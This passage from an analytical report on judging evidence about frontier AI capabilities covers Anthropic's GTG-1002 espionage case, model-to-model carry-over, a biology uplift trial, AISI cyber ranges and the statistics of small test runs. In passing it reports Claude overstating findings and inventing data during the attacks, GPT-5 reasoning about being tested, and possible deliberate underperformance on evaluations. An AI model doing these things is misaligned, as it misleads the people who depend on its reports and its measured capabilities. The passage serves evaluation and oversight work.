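Each such assurance also applies to one model at one time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave updated answers, this time to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers, whom it named GTG-1002, had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about thirty organisations and had broken into a handful. The full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), states as fact that a Chinese state-sponsored group carried out the attacks, while in the accompanying post Anthropic wrote that it assessed this "with high confidence".

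The report describes how the attackers worked in some detail, going through six phases of the operation and giving examples in which Claude worked for hours and a human then spent minutes reviewing the results. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, citing the volume and pace of requests. It also disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data. The report gives no grounds for its claim about who the attackers were.

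The Stack quoted a security consultant who complained that Anthropic had given defenders no indicators of compromise and no hint about the attribution. Indicators of compromise are technical traces, such as the attackers' tools or the addresses of their computers. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explained that without them other organisations could not check whether the same campaign had hit them. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic with disclosing the attacks but wanted prompts, code samples and failures, so that defenders could see what AI had added to standard tools.

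Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied with some reasons for linking the campaign to the Chinese state in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He said the infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with earlier Chinese state-sponsored hacking, the targets fit the interests of China's Ministry of State Security, and the operators kept office hours and took weekends off. He also said that he could not disclose everything, and that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and research labs.

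In December, Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified under oath to two subcommittees of the U.S. House of Representatives. In his written statement, he based the high confidence on the choice of targets, a work schedule that followed Chinese lunch breaks and national holidays, and technical evidence from the network the attackers used to disguise themselves.

These grounds make the attribution more credible than it was in November, but some are stronger than others. Many people in the same time zone keep the same office hours, and a careful impostor could copy them. The infrastructure is probably the best evidence, but outsiders cannot inspect it. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that it was odd for a Chinese state group to use a closely monitored American model, and suggested that the hackers wanted people to notice. The Express Tribune reported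 that Beijing denied any involvement, which is weak evidence either way, since a guilty government would probably say the same.

The descriptor should also cover the source's motives. Anthropic sells Claude for cyber defence, and Graham used the same testimony to argue for keeping advanced chips from China. An intelligence analyst would have to mention both facts, though neither makes the attribution false.

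The report's claims deserve different grades. One defensible set, as of Graham's testimony, is this:

| Claim | Basis | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers used Claude against about thirty organisations | Anthropic's records of its own service | Victims unnamed, indicators not public | B2 |
| Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work | Volume and timing of requests | Anthropic could see only Claude usage, and published no method for the estimate | B3 |
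| A Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible | Infrastructure, targets and working hours | The strongest evidence is private | B3 |

The 80 to 90% figure is Claude's share of the "tactical work", not of the whole operation. It excludes the labour of building the framework that directed Claude. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built this framework and that it was the hardest part of the system.

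Anthropic (2026) gave more evidence for its attribution in a later case, involving a Russian espionage actor it calls GTG-20006. It cited one operator's language, online handle and methods, along with public reporting that links the actor to the group known as Midnight Blizzard. Outsiders can at least compare an attribution like this with other people's work.

### Many reports, one origin

Repeating Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 does not add a second observation, so it cannot raise a claim to a 1 on the Admiralty scale. By the end of 2025, an author could have found plenty of such repetition. The House Homeland Security Committee (2025) repeated the attribution in an official letter, clearly crediting Anthropic. MITRE ATT&CK's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, lists 26 techniques, all citing the same reference. Its details match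 Anthropic's report, although MITRE softened the attribution to a "likely China nexus".

Details can also change in the retelling. Malpedia's *GTG-1002*, an entry in a malware encyclopedia, describes an 18-month campaign focused on military and energy data. Neither detail is in Anthropic's report, and Graham testified that Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. Lee's *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* describes about thirty US targets, whereas Graham's statement describes foreign governments and global companies. Anthropic's own post first claimed "thousands of requests per second", which the company corrected a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. Two careful articles could therefore disagree, and an author who had not saved a copy of the first version could not explain why.

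Assessors can avoid counting the same evidence more than once by tracing each account to whoever ran the test or saw the logs, and counting those origins instead of the publications. If ten articles cite the same thirty runs of Model A, the evidence is still only thirty runs. A second analysis of the same transcripts may catch a grading error, but it cannot show what a different prompt would have produced.

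Assessors need to check first whether a leaked document is genuine and whether an anonymous source was in a position to know. Such sources may disclose an embarrassing fact that no one else will, as with the employee who explained the o1 system card. They can justify a direct question to the developer, but a claim that a model is safe should not depend on them.

### The source statement for Model A

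The December author asks the March evaluators about their funding, their agreement with the developer and anything they left out. With these answers (invented, like the rest of the case) the author writes:

The result comes from one evaluation by an independent nonprofit that has tested similar models since 2024. The evaluators ran Model A themselves and supplied complete logs, and a specialist in the field graded all 30 runs. The developer gave them free access and reviewed the report for confidential material, but requested no changes. It said it knew of no method that would greatly improve performance, which the evaluators could not verify. They did not try the high reasoning setting. Two later articles and a ministry briefing cite the same 30 runs and add no evidence. The tests date from 9 to 12 March 2026, and the developer has since replaced the model. Confidence in sourcing is high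 for Model A's performance under the tested conditions, and the source's grade is B2.

The B reflects the source's good record over a short period. The 2 reflects that no one has independently repeated the result, as a 1 would require. The untried reasoning setting does not lower the grade, because the claim is only that Model A failed thirty times under the conditions recorded in the logs. A claim that Model A could not do the task would need a separate, lower grade.

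The evaluators could have written almost the same statement on 13 March, and the logs are as accurate in December as they were then. The source is still strong, although the developer has replaced the model. If an anonymous user had claimed in November that Model B completed the task, that claim would have been a newer but far weaker source, perhaps an F6.

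## Deciding whether an earlier result supports a claim about current models

The March logs are good evidence about Model A, but the December report is about current models. Using the logs in the report requires carry-over, the inference from a result on an earlier model to a claim about a current one. How reliable this inference is depends mainly on whether the earlier model succeeded or failed.

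If Model A had completed the task in March, the author could write "current models can do X" with little extra work, because a successor can usually do what its predecessor could. If the developer had also published Model A's weights, the author would not need that assumption, because Model A would still be a current model.

Model A failed, though, and a failure is much harder to apply to current models than a success. It supports "current models cannot do X" only if no change since March would have let the model succeed, and developers release successors because they have changed something.

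### How far a success carries over

There is decent evidence that later models can do more than earlier ones. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI on five benchmarks, with the same prompts and computing budgets. For a sixth benchmark, they used results that AISI, their employer, had already collected on 71 hacking exercises. They counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two separate attempts. On all six benchmarks, later generations could solve a larger share of the tasks by this measure. The gain was large in advanced mathematics and hacking, but slight on one of the coding benchmarks.

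These are averages, so a model could learn to do twenty more tasks but become unable to do the one that matters to an assessor. None of the benchmarks covers work on biological weapons. It is reasonable to assume that a successor keeps an earlier model's abilities, but there are four exceptions to check.

A newer model may lack an ability that an earlier one had. The developer might have replaced the earlier model with a cheaper one, or deliberately removed hazardous biology from the training data. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template written for an imaginary developer, includes such filtering among its safety measures. Some apparent losses result from which version was tested, as when OpenAI published scores from a weaker checkpoint under o1's name.

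A successor may also have the ability but refuse to use it. The claim "current models can do X" is then true of the model with its safeguards off, but misleading about the public version until someone gets around the refusals.

Access to models may have narrowed. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Anthropic released the stronger version of Claude Mythos Preview to participants in its Project Glasswing programme. A model with the ability existed, but an ordinary criminal could not simply sign up to use it. A report on what criminals can do needs to address access separately from capability.

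A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, and METR's staff saw GPT-5 reason about being tested. If Model B failed a task that Model A had completed, the evaluators should look for deliberate underperformance or a fault in the test before they report that Model B lacks the ability.

### What a failure needs before it carries over

The inference from "Model A failed" to "current models cannot" requires four further premises. All four must hold for the strongest model from every developer, not only for Model B.

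| Premise | What it means | Does it hold for Model B? |
|---|---|---|
| Similar capability | No current model is much better at X than Model A was | Probably not; Model B scores 6 points higher on a general index |
| Adequate elicitation | The March test brought out what Model A could do | Doubtful; the evaluators never tried the high reasoning setting |
| No new tools | Current models have no useful tools that Model A lacked in the test | No; Model B comes with web search |
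| Same task validity | A model that fails the test task still cannot do the dangerous thing | Unknown; web search may offer a way round the step the test measures |

The author can therefore conclude very little about Model B from the March result. Model B may still be unable to do X, but the author would need other evidence to say so.

The elicitation premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because scores can depend heavily on the computing budget. McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million added an average of 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That average comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, a far larger increase in the limit added almost nothing. All ten models that attempted the hacking exercises were still improving at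 50 million tokens, while Model A had 500,000 tokens per run.

Newer models also tended to make better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models' scores levelled off early as the budget grew, while later models' scores generally kept rising. A test with a budget limit that was adequate for Model A could therefore miss more of what Model B can do.

The larger budget also helped more when the models received feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions, it added 15.5 points when the software told the models whether each answer was right, and 8.3 points without that feedback. Hackers often get such feedback from the attempt itself, since a break-in either works or doesn't, while someone growing cells may wait days for it. An evaluator who withholds feedback may therefore understate a cyber threat more than a biological one.

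In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute list three assumptions behind any claim that an existing model lacks dangerous abilities. The evaluators must have considered every relevant route to harm, any model that can do the dangerous task must also be able to do the test task, and the elicitation must have been adequate. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state assumptions like these publicly.

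Barnett and Thiergart add seven assumptions for forecasts about future models. The December author is in much the same position as someone making such a forecast, because Model B exists but nobody has tested it on X. One assumption is that evaluators have tracked everything that raises capability, including data, architecture and computing power. Another is that evaluators can turn those inputs into accurate forecasts, though they point out that nobody has a track record of doing so.

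They propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. If the justifications are inadequate, they say, development should stop. They think evaluators could justify the elicitation assumption for misuse by people, provided the evaluators have much freer access to the model than an attacker would. They don't see how anyone could currently justify it for harm by a model acting on its own, because the model might hold back or find methods that no human evaluator had considered.

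Barnett and Thiergart believe that many of the assumptions cannot currently be justified, so their rule would probably halt most work at the frontier. Some readers will reject the rule for that reason, but listing the assumptions is still worthwhile because it takes a page and shows reviewers exactly where to disagree. Barnett and Thiergart want evaluators to keep running tests even when they cannot defend the assumptions, and object only to using such tests to argue that a system is safe.

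Task validity can also fail because of how developers trained the newer model. Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that a benchmark supports a claim about an ability only if somebody has validated the benchmark for that system. The same score can warrant different conclusions about two models with different training histories. For example, a model that practised on hundreds of similar puzzles may pass without having the broader skill. This weakens the evidence from successes as well as failures. Schmon proposes a short Validity Transfer Report in which people who publish benchmarks state the assumptions involved. The December author can start by asking Model B's developer whether the model's training included tasks like X.

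### A laboratory trial with mid-2025 models

The laboratory trial that Musheno describes is a real case resembling Model A. It was careful and its results were mostly negative, but newer models have since overtaken the ones it tested. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

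Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants received safety training and a short course on using language models, but no other teaching and no advice on which materials to choose. They worked on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had made them.

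Four people with access to the models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%). The result that came closest to a clear benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with the models and 55.3% without. This difference was not quite statistically significant (P = 0.059), although it was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval ranges from a moderate hindrance to well over a doubling. Their estimate for the whole core sequence was 1.32, with a similarly wide interval. People with the models also got further through the procedures, with higher completion rates at 21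 of the 22 tracked steps.

The main result is weaker than it looks because, at the completion rates Hong and colleagues observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. They had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish.

The trial supports the conclusion that access to the models tested probably gave novices some help with individual steps, but probably did not multiply their success on a typical task by three or more. It does not support the claim that mid-2025 models gave novices no help. The label "mid-2025" also covers a changing set of models, because GPT-5 was available only for the last 12 sessions and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last five.

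The study by Hong and colleagues is a good source. They registered the main outcome in advance and openly report the disappointing statistical power. One of the two funders represented on the advisory board was the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, but the funders had no authority over the design.

Much less carries over to the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate "worst-case frontier risk" or what people could do with additional tools. The upper limit of 2.62 should apply only to the models they tested, because it is a numerical inability claim and needs all four premises.

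The reasons people failed can help show whether the result still applies. In the DNA task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong reagents. A better model could fix this, and Hong and colleagues mention newer biology systems that make fewer such errors. Other obstacles had more to do with the people and the work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, 40% of participants with model access never uploaded an image for analysis, and the heaviest users did no better at growing cells. Those habits may change more slowly than the models, although people are also learning to use AI better.

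A report in December could therefore cite the trial as evidence that benchmark scores may overstate what novices gain in a real laboratory. It could also say that models help novices with some procedures, since later models are unlikely to help less. It should not cite the trial as evidence that novices with current models would still fail.

### A simulated network attack, February to May 2026

AISI's cyber tests show how quickly a failed result can become outdated. AISI estimates that its simulated 32-step network attack, The Last Ones, would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. In May, AISI reported 6 completions in 10 attempts by a newer checkpoint.

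No model had completed the attack in March, but the step counts gave some reason to think one soon might, because a model that gets halfway through is much closer to success than one that fails at the start. The December author should therefore ask how far each of Model A's thirty runs got, because "0 of 30" doesn't show this.

The two Mythos Preview results also show that one model name can cover versions with different capabilities. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Anthropic gave its partners the newer checkpoint, so the April figure of 3 in 10 was for a different version from the one in use. Epoch AI attributes to the same confusion part of a public argument about whether Mythos Preview was better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. People who thought it was no better were roughly right about the earlier checkpoint.

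The change from 3 to 6 successes is not strong evidence by itself that the newer checkpoint was better. If the two were equally capable, a gap at least that large would still appear more than one time in three. Epoch AI, though, considers the newer version much stronger. The earlier step from no completions to three refutes any claim that models cannot complete the attack, however uncertain the success rate. Help Net Security reports that GPT-5.5 also finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, so the ability was not confined to one developer.

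The model's success in AISI's simulation also has limits as evidence. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI as saying that it directed the model to attack, gave it network access and used vulnerable networks. The result is good evidence of how a later model would do in the same simulation. To conclude that later models can break into a well-defended company, an author would need to show that success in the simulation predicts success against such companies.

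AISI also limited each attempt to 100 million tokens, and The Decoder reports that performance in the April test was still rising at that limit. The author can't fill the gap with a trend line either, because AISI could not tell in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* whether the two models that beat its earlier trends marked a new, faster one.

### The European rule for similar models

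Nobody can repeat every test on every release, so regulators and developers need rules for when an earlier assessment is enough. The most explicit rule is in the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025), which the European Commission describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The rule allows a developer to treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk.

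The reference model must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have gone through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, with a report to the EU's AI Office. The developer must know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must also meet three conditions. The table applies them to the invented case as if Model A were an accepted reference model.

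| Condition for the new model | Model B compared with Model A |
|---|---|
| The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about | Doubtful, because web search may open new routes |
| Its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are no higher, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk | Doubtful; Model B is 6 points higher on a general index, but the rule asks for benchmarks relevant to the risk |
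| There is no known difference in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially | Probably not met, because of web search and the higher default reasoning setting |

The rule fits the asymmetry well because a reassuring assessment carries over only to a model that is no more capable in any relevant way. The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. A qualifying model is exempt from independent outside testing, and its developer need not publish a summary of the safety report.

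Developers who sign the Code must also complete a full assessment before they put a model on the market, and another if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The Code's examples of such grounds include further training, new tools, more computing power at the time of use, a serious incident with a similar model, and better evaluation methods. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Between full assessments, developers run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a set interval or amount of training.

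A developer must also update the safety report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe.

Model A would probably have needed a new assessment under these rules even if its developer had only added web search and raised the reasoning setting, so it would be odd to require less when the developer has also changed the model.

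METR's template instead treats similarity to earlier models as evidence of risk. It names three models, including Claude Opus 4, whose developers took precautions because the models might give non-experts serious help with biological or chemical weapons. If a new model gets similar scores on the relevant benchmarks, its developer presumes that it has reached that level of risk, unless later evidence such as a laboratory trial indicates otherwise.

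Hong and colleagues' trial is too weak for a developer to cite as the evidence, even though its participants used Opus 4. The trial had a less than even chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The argument for rules like these is that evaluations are expensive and slow. The Code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, and its drafters accept that developers need not repeat assessments that still apply. Hong and colleagues' laboratory work took eight weeks, and they published almost six months after it ended. That same month, Anthropic released Opus 4.6, two generations after the Opus 4 that their participants had used. If evaluators repeated a trial like that for every minor update, they would always be reporting on old models and would have no time left to design better tests.

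There are good objections, however. Light-weight benchmarks may miss the particular skill that matters, and McFadyen and colleagues' results suggest that tests on small budgets miss more as models improve. If both models already get nearly full marks, equal scores show very little. The developer also decides whether the models are similar, and deciding that they are removes the requirement for outside testers, who might have disagreed. Finally, the Code allows developers to disregard minor increases, and its conditions for reference models don't clearly prevent them from comparing each model with the one before it, so a series of minor increases could add up to a major one.

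These objections suggest that a developer or assessor who relies on similarity between models should run at least a small test of the dangerous task itself, though they don't justify a full assessment for every release. Anthropic's comparison of Opus 5.5 with Mythos 5.1 came close to a small test of this kind.

### A bridge test for Model B

A bridge test repeats an earlier evaluation on a successor model, at a smaller scale, to check whether the old conclusion still holds. In the invented case, the author's office can pay for ten runs, and the March evaluators agree to do them on Model B.

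Ten runs are usually enough to disprove a claim that Model B cannot do the task, if it in fact succeeds fairly often. If it succeeds one time in five, the chance of at least one success in ten runs is 89%. If it succeeds one time in twenty, the chance falls to 40%. Ten failures would therefore be weak evidence that Model B cannot do the task, and the author should accept this before the test begins.

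The evaluators use the same task, success criteria and specialist grader as in March, and again switch off the content filter. If they changed any of these, nobody could tell whether a different result came from Model B or from the change to the test.

The settings are harder to choose. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets over a wide range, which would favour repeating the March conditions. But the report is about what current models can do, and the March conditions might conceal that. The evaluators therefore switch on web search, use the high reasoning setting and allow 5 million tokens per run. They also record how many tokens the model had used when it succeeded, so they can check whether each success came within the old limit of 500,000. This allows a rough comparison with March without extra runs.

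With web search, the model might find a published solution to the test or reach real systems, as AISI's agents did. So the evaluators give it a filtered search tool that cannot contact other sites directly, and the grader reads the full transcript of every successful attempt to check for cheating.

Before the first run, the author also writes down what each outcome will mean. If at least one run is a genuine success, the author will report that a current model can do X. If none is, the author will report that Model B failed ten times under the stated conditions, and will have to defend the four premises to make any broader claim.

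The evaluators run the test from 7 to 9 December, and Model B succeeds in 2 of the 10 runs. The grader confirms that both successes are genuine. They came after 1.8 million and 3.1 million tokens. With the March limit, the evaluators would have stopped both runs before they succeeded and recorded ten failures.

| Claim | Does the bridge test settle it? |
|---|---|
| Model B completed X twice in ten runs in December | Yes, as a record of what happened |
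| Model B can do X | Yes; one genuine success would have been enough |
| Current models can do X | Yes, because Model B is available in December |
| Current models cannot do X reliably enough to matter | It refutes this if an attacker can afford several attempts, but not if one failure would end the attack |
| Model B succeeds about one time in five | No; ten runs leave a wide range of possible rates |
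| Model B is better at X than Model A | No; the tools, reasoning setting and budget changed as well |
| Model A could not do X in March | No; it never had the larger budget |
| Members of the public can get Model B to do X | No; the evaluators had switched off the content filter |
| Somebody using Model B could cause the harm itself | No; that depends on how well the test task represents the real one |

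The easiest missing evidence to collect is how Model A performs under the December settings. If the developer still offers Model A, the evaluators can run it ten times under those settings. A success would show that Model A had the ability and that the March test was too restrictive to find it. If all ten runs failed, that would be weak evidence that Model B is more capable.

Neither result would change the main finding that at least one current model can do X. A minister who reads it will probably ask how often the model succeeds, and two successes in ten runs give only a rough estimate.

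## Putting numbers on the remaining uncertainty

The author has two results to use in answering the minister. Model A succeeded in 0 of 30 runs in March, and Model B succeeded in 2 of 10 in December. Standard formulas turn each result into a range of plausible success rates. Combining the two results, or predicting how an untested model will do, requires assumptions that cannot be derived from the runs.

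### What thirty failures rule out

Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of success on every run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. An evaluator who has seen only failures can work out how high *p* would have to be for such a streak to become improbable, with 5% as the usual cut-off. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives:

*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

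Model A failed all 30 runs, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on its true success rate is about 9.5%. A model with a higher success rate would fail all 30 runs less than 5% of the time. The results give no lower bound above zero, because a model that can never do the task would also fail every run. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same upper bound, here 10%.

The bound applies only to Model A with medium reasoning, no web search and 500,000 tokens per run. Even under those conditions, it allows a success rate of 9.5%, at which an attacker who could try twenty times would succeed at least once 86% of the time. To bring the bound down to 1%, the evaluators would need 299 runs with no successes. That is easy with multiple-choice questions, but very expensive when each run takes hours and a specialist has to grade it.

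ChatGPT agent failed all 16 attempts at a simulated network attack, so the upper bound on its success rate is 17%. It later succeeded in one of 30 attempts, or about 3%, which is consistent with the earlier result.

### What ten runs show about a success rate

Model B succeeded in two of its ten runs (20%), but the 95% confidence interval for its success rate extends from about 2.5% to 56%. This is the "exact" or Clopper–Pearson interval. A model whose true success rate was at the lower limit would succeed two or more times in ten runs only 2.5% of the time, and one at the upper limit would succeed two or fewer times only 2.5% of the time.

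The choice of method matters with so few runs. The simplest formula assumes a bell curve and gives an interval from −5% to 45%, even though a success rate can't be negative. Another common method, the Wilson interval, gives 6% to 51%. The author should pick a method before seeing the result and name it in the report. More runs would help much more than a better formula. With 20 successes in 100 runs, the exact interval would be about 13% to 29%.

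Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, write that most published evaluations, including some of the most widely cited, report a single figure without quantifying its uncertainty. To test how much a score depends on the wording of the questions, they gave seven small open-weight models reworded versions of eight sets of benchmark questions. In 38 of the 56 combinations of model and question set, the original wording produced a systematically higher or lower score than the average over the rewordings. The largest differences were about 15 percentage points. Larger models may be less sensitive, although Jo and Wilson found some of the same bias in GPT-4.1.

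This is a problem for the March result because the evaluators gave Model A the same prompt in all 30 runs. The 9.5% bound allows for luck between runs, but not for the possibility that a different prompt would have worked.

Thirty runs of one task also reveal little about similar tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between runs only on the rest. If X resembles the tasks that GPT-5 always failed, thirty more runs would all have failed, while thirty runs of a slightly different task might all have succeeded.

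When a test includes many tasks, evaluators can use a clustered bootstrap to account for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. They recalculate the result many times from random resamples of the data, drawing whole tasks or families of tasks instead of individual runs, and measure the spread of the results. An evaluator with only one task cannot do this and should say so.

### Giving the March runs less weight

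The author might hope to narrow Model B's interval by adding the March runs. Pooling all 40 runs gives a success rate of 5%, but this treats the two models and the two sets of conditions as equivalent. Ignoring the March runs treats them as irrelevant. The power prior is a compromise between the two:

*updated belief ∝ starting belief × likelihood of the December runs × (likelihood of the March runs)^w*

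The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and "likelihood" here means the probability of the observed results if the success rate were *p*. The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1. At 0.2, thirty failures count as six. With a uniform prior, which treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, the estimate for Model B is 3 / (12 + 30*w*).

| Weight on the March runs | Failures that count | Estimated success rate for Model B | 95% interval |
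|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 7% | 1.5% to 17% |
| 0.2 | 6 | 17% | 4% to 36% |
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 6% to 52% |

The last estimate is 25% rather than 20% because a uniform prior has the same effect as adding one success and one failure to the data.

The choice of weight changes the estimate more than threefold, and no formula supplies it. The weight reflects how relevant a test of Model A is to Model B, which depends on what the developer and the evaluators changed. Some statistical methods estimate it from how well the old and new results agree, but two successes in 40 runs give very little information about that agreement. If both models had the same success rate, both successes would fall among the ten December runs about 6% of the time.

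The author therefore has to either argue for a weight or show the whole table. Here a weight near zero is easy to defend, because both of Model B's successes took more tokens than the March evaluators allowed.

The power prior has a worse problem when models are improving. Giving the old runs less weight moves the estimate towards the starting belief, which represents ignorance and doesn't include the trend. Suppose Model A had succeeded in 27 of 30 runs and nobody had tested Model B. With full weight on the old runs, the estimate for Model B would be 88%. With a weight of 0.2 it would fall to 80%, and with no weight to 50%. The older the evidence, the less capable Model B would appear, though a successor is usually at least as capable. In the real March case the discount raises the estimate, but only because Model A scored zero.

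### Adding an assumed improvement

An author who expects Model B to be better can include that expectation in the calculation, usually by adding a gain to the log-odds of success, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). This keeps the success rate from passing 100%, as it could if the author added percentage points instead.

A success rate of 5% has log-odds of −2.94. A gain of 2 brings this to −0.94, which is a success rate of 28%. A gain of 4 brings it to 1.06, or 74%. A gain of 2 multiplies the ordinary odds by about 7, and a gain of 4 multiplies them by about 55.

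| Model A's assumed success rate | After a gain of 2 | After a gain of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 36% |
| 5% | 28% | 74% |
| 9.5% | 44% | 85% |

Thirty failures are compatible with all three starting rates, and also with a rate of 0.01%, from which even a gain of 4 would reach only 0.5%. The prediction depends on the starting rate and the gain, and the March test provides neither, so extrapolating from a score of zero can support almost any conclusion. The extrapolation is more useful if the logs show how far each failed run got, or if evaluators have measured the gain between earlier pairs of models on similar tasks.

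The bridge test rules out some of these combinations. If Model A's rate was 5% and the gain was 4, the chance of Model B having two or fewer successes in ten runs would be only about 1 in 2,000. With a gain of 2, the chance would be more than 4 in 10. The gain here includes the effect of the new test conditions as well as any improvement in the model.

### Placing models and tasks on one scale

Evaluators can estimate the gain instead of assuming it if many models have attempted many of the same tasks. The method is item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each AI model an ability θ and each task a difficulty *b*, and predicts:

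*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))*

Both numbers are in log-odds units, so the gain from Model A to Model B is the difference between their abilities.

*CWE-bench* (2026), a security benchmark for AI agents, applies the formula to 250 tasks that each agent attempted four times. On a task of median difficulty, the predicted success rates for three tiers of agents are 77%, 61% and 42%. The top and bottom tiers differ by about 1.5 log-odds units, so on a harder task that the bottom tier solves 5% of the time, the top tier should succeed about 20% of the time. The strongest agent would probably fail more than half the time on 66 of the tasks (95% interval 48 to 78).

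A common scale helps the December author only if somebody can place X on it. When every model has failed a task, the results set no upper limit on its difficulty. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and suspect that the method overestimates the difficulty of the newest and hardest benchmarks because few models have done well on them. With a dangerous task, the same error would make a successor's first success look less likely than it is.

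Ho and colleagues' formula also includes a slope for each benchmark, which determines how much an increase in general ability raises the score. Model B is 6 points above Model A on a general index, but nobody has measured the slope for X. If each point adds a third of a log-odds unit on X, the gain is 2 units and the predicted rate rises from 5% to 28%. If each point adds two thirds, the gain is 4 units and the predicted rate rises from 5% to 74%.

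Models also specialise in ways that a single number doesn't show. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. A model could gain 6 points in general ability without getting any better at X.

Common scales can still shorten bridge tests. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. For several benchmarks, about ten questions, each chosen based on the previous answers, were enough to recover the full score. These benchmarks measure traits such as truthfulness and readiness to refuse, so the reduction may be smaller for long tasks that test dangerous capabilities.

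*Agent psychometrics* (2026) estimates how much a coding agent's language model and scaffold each contribute to its ability. It predicts how capable a new combination of the two will be, then revises that estimate after each result. With enough such data, the December author could tell how much of Model B's success came from its new tools.

### How well earlier models have predicted later ones

Researchers can check these methods by fitting them to older models and comparing the predictions with later models' results. Ho and colleagues extended the trend in the best models' general ability from September 2024, and their forecast for the following year was slightly too low. They chose that date as close to the worst case, because models that reason at length before answering appeared just afterwards. The small error is a fairly good result for general ability, but it does not show that the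 method can predict success on a particular task.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) predicted a ceiling instead of an average. For each amount of computing power used in training, they estimated the score that 98% of open-weight models would not exceed, then checked this ceiling against models from the next period, usually about three months later. The share of new models under the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98% on four of six benchmarks, but the ceiling in mathematics kept rising.

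The four stable benchmarks offer an assessor little reassurance. Zhang and colleagues compared only models whose training compute fell within the range of their earlier data, so this part of the study did not test predictions about larger models. An assessor also cannot know in advance whether a dangerous skill will behave like the stable benchmarks or like mathematics.

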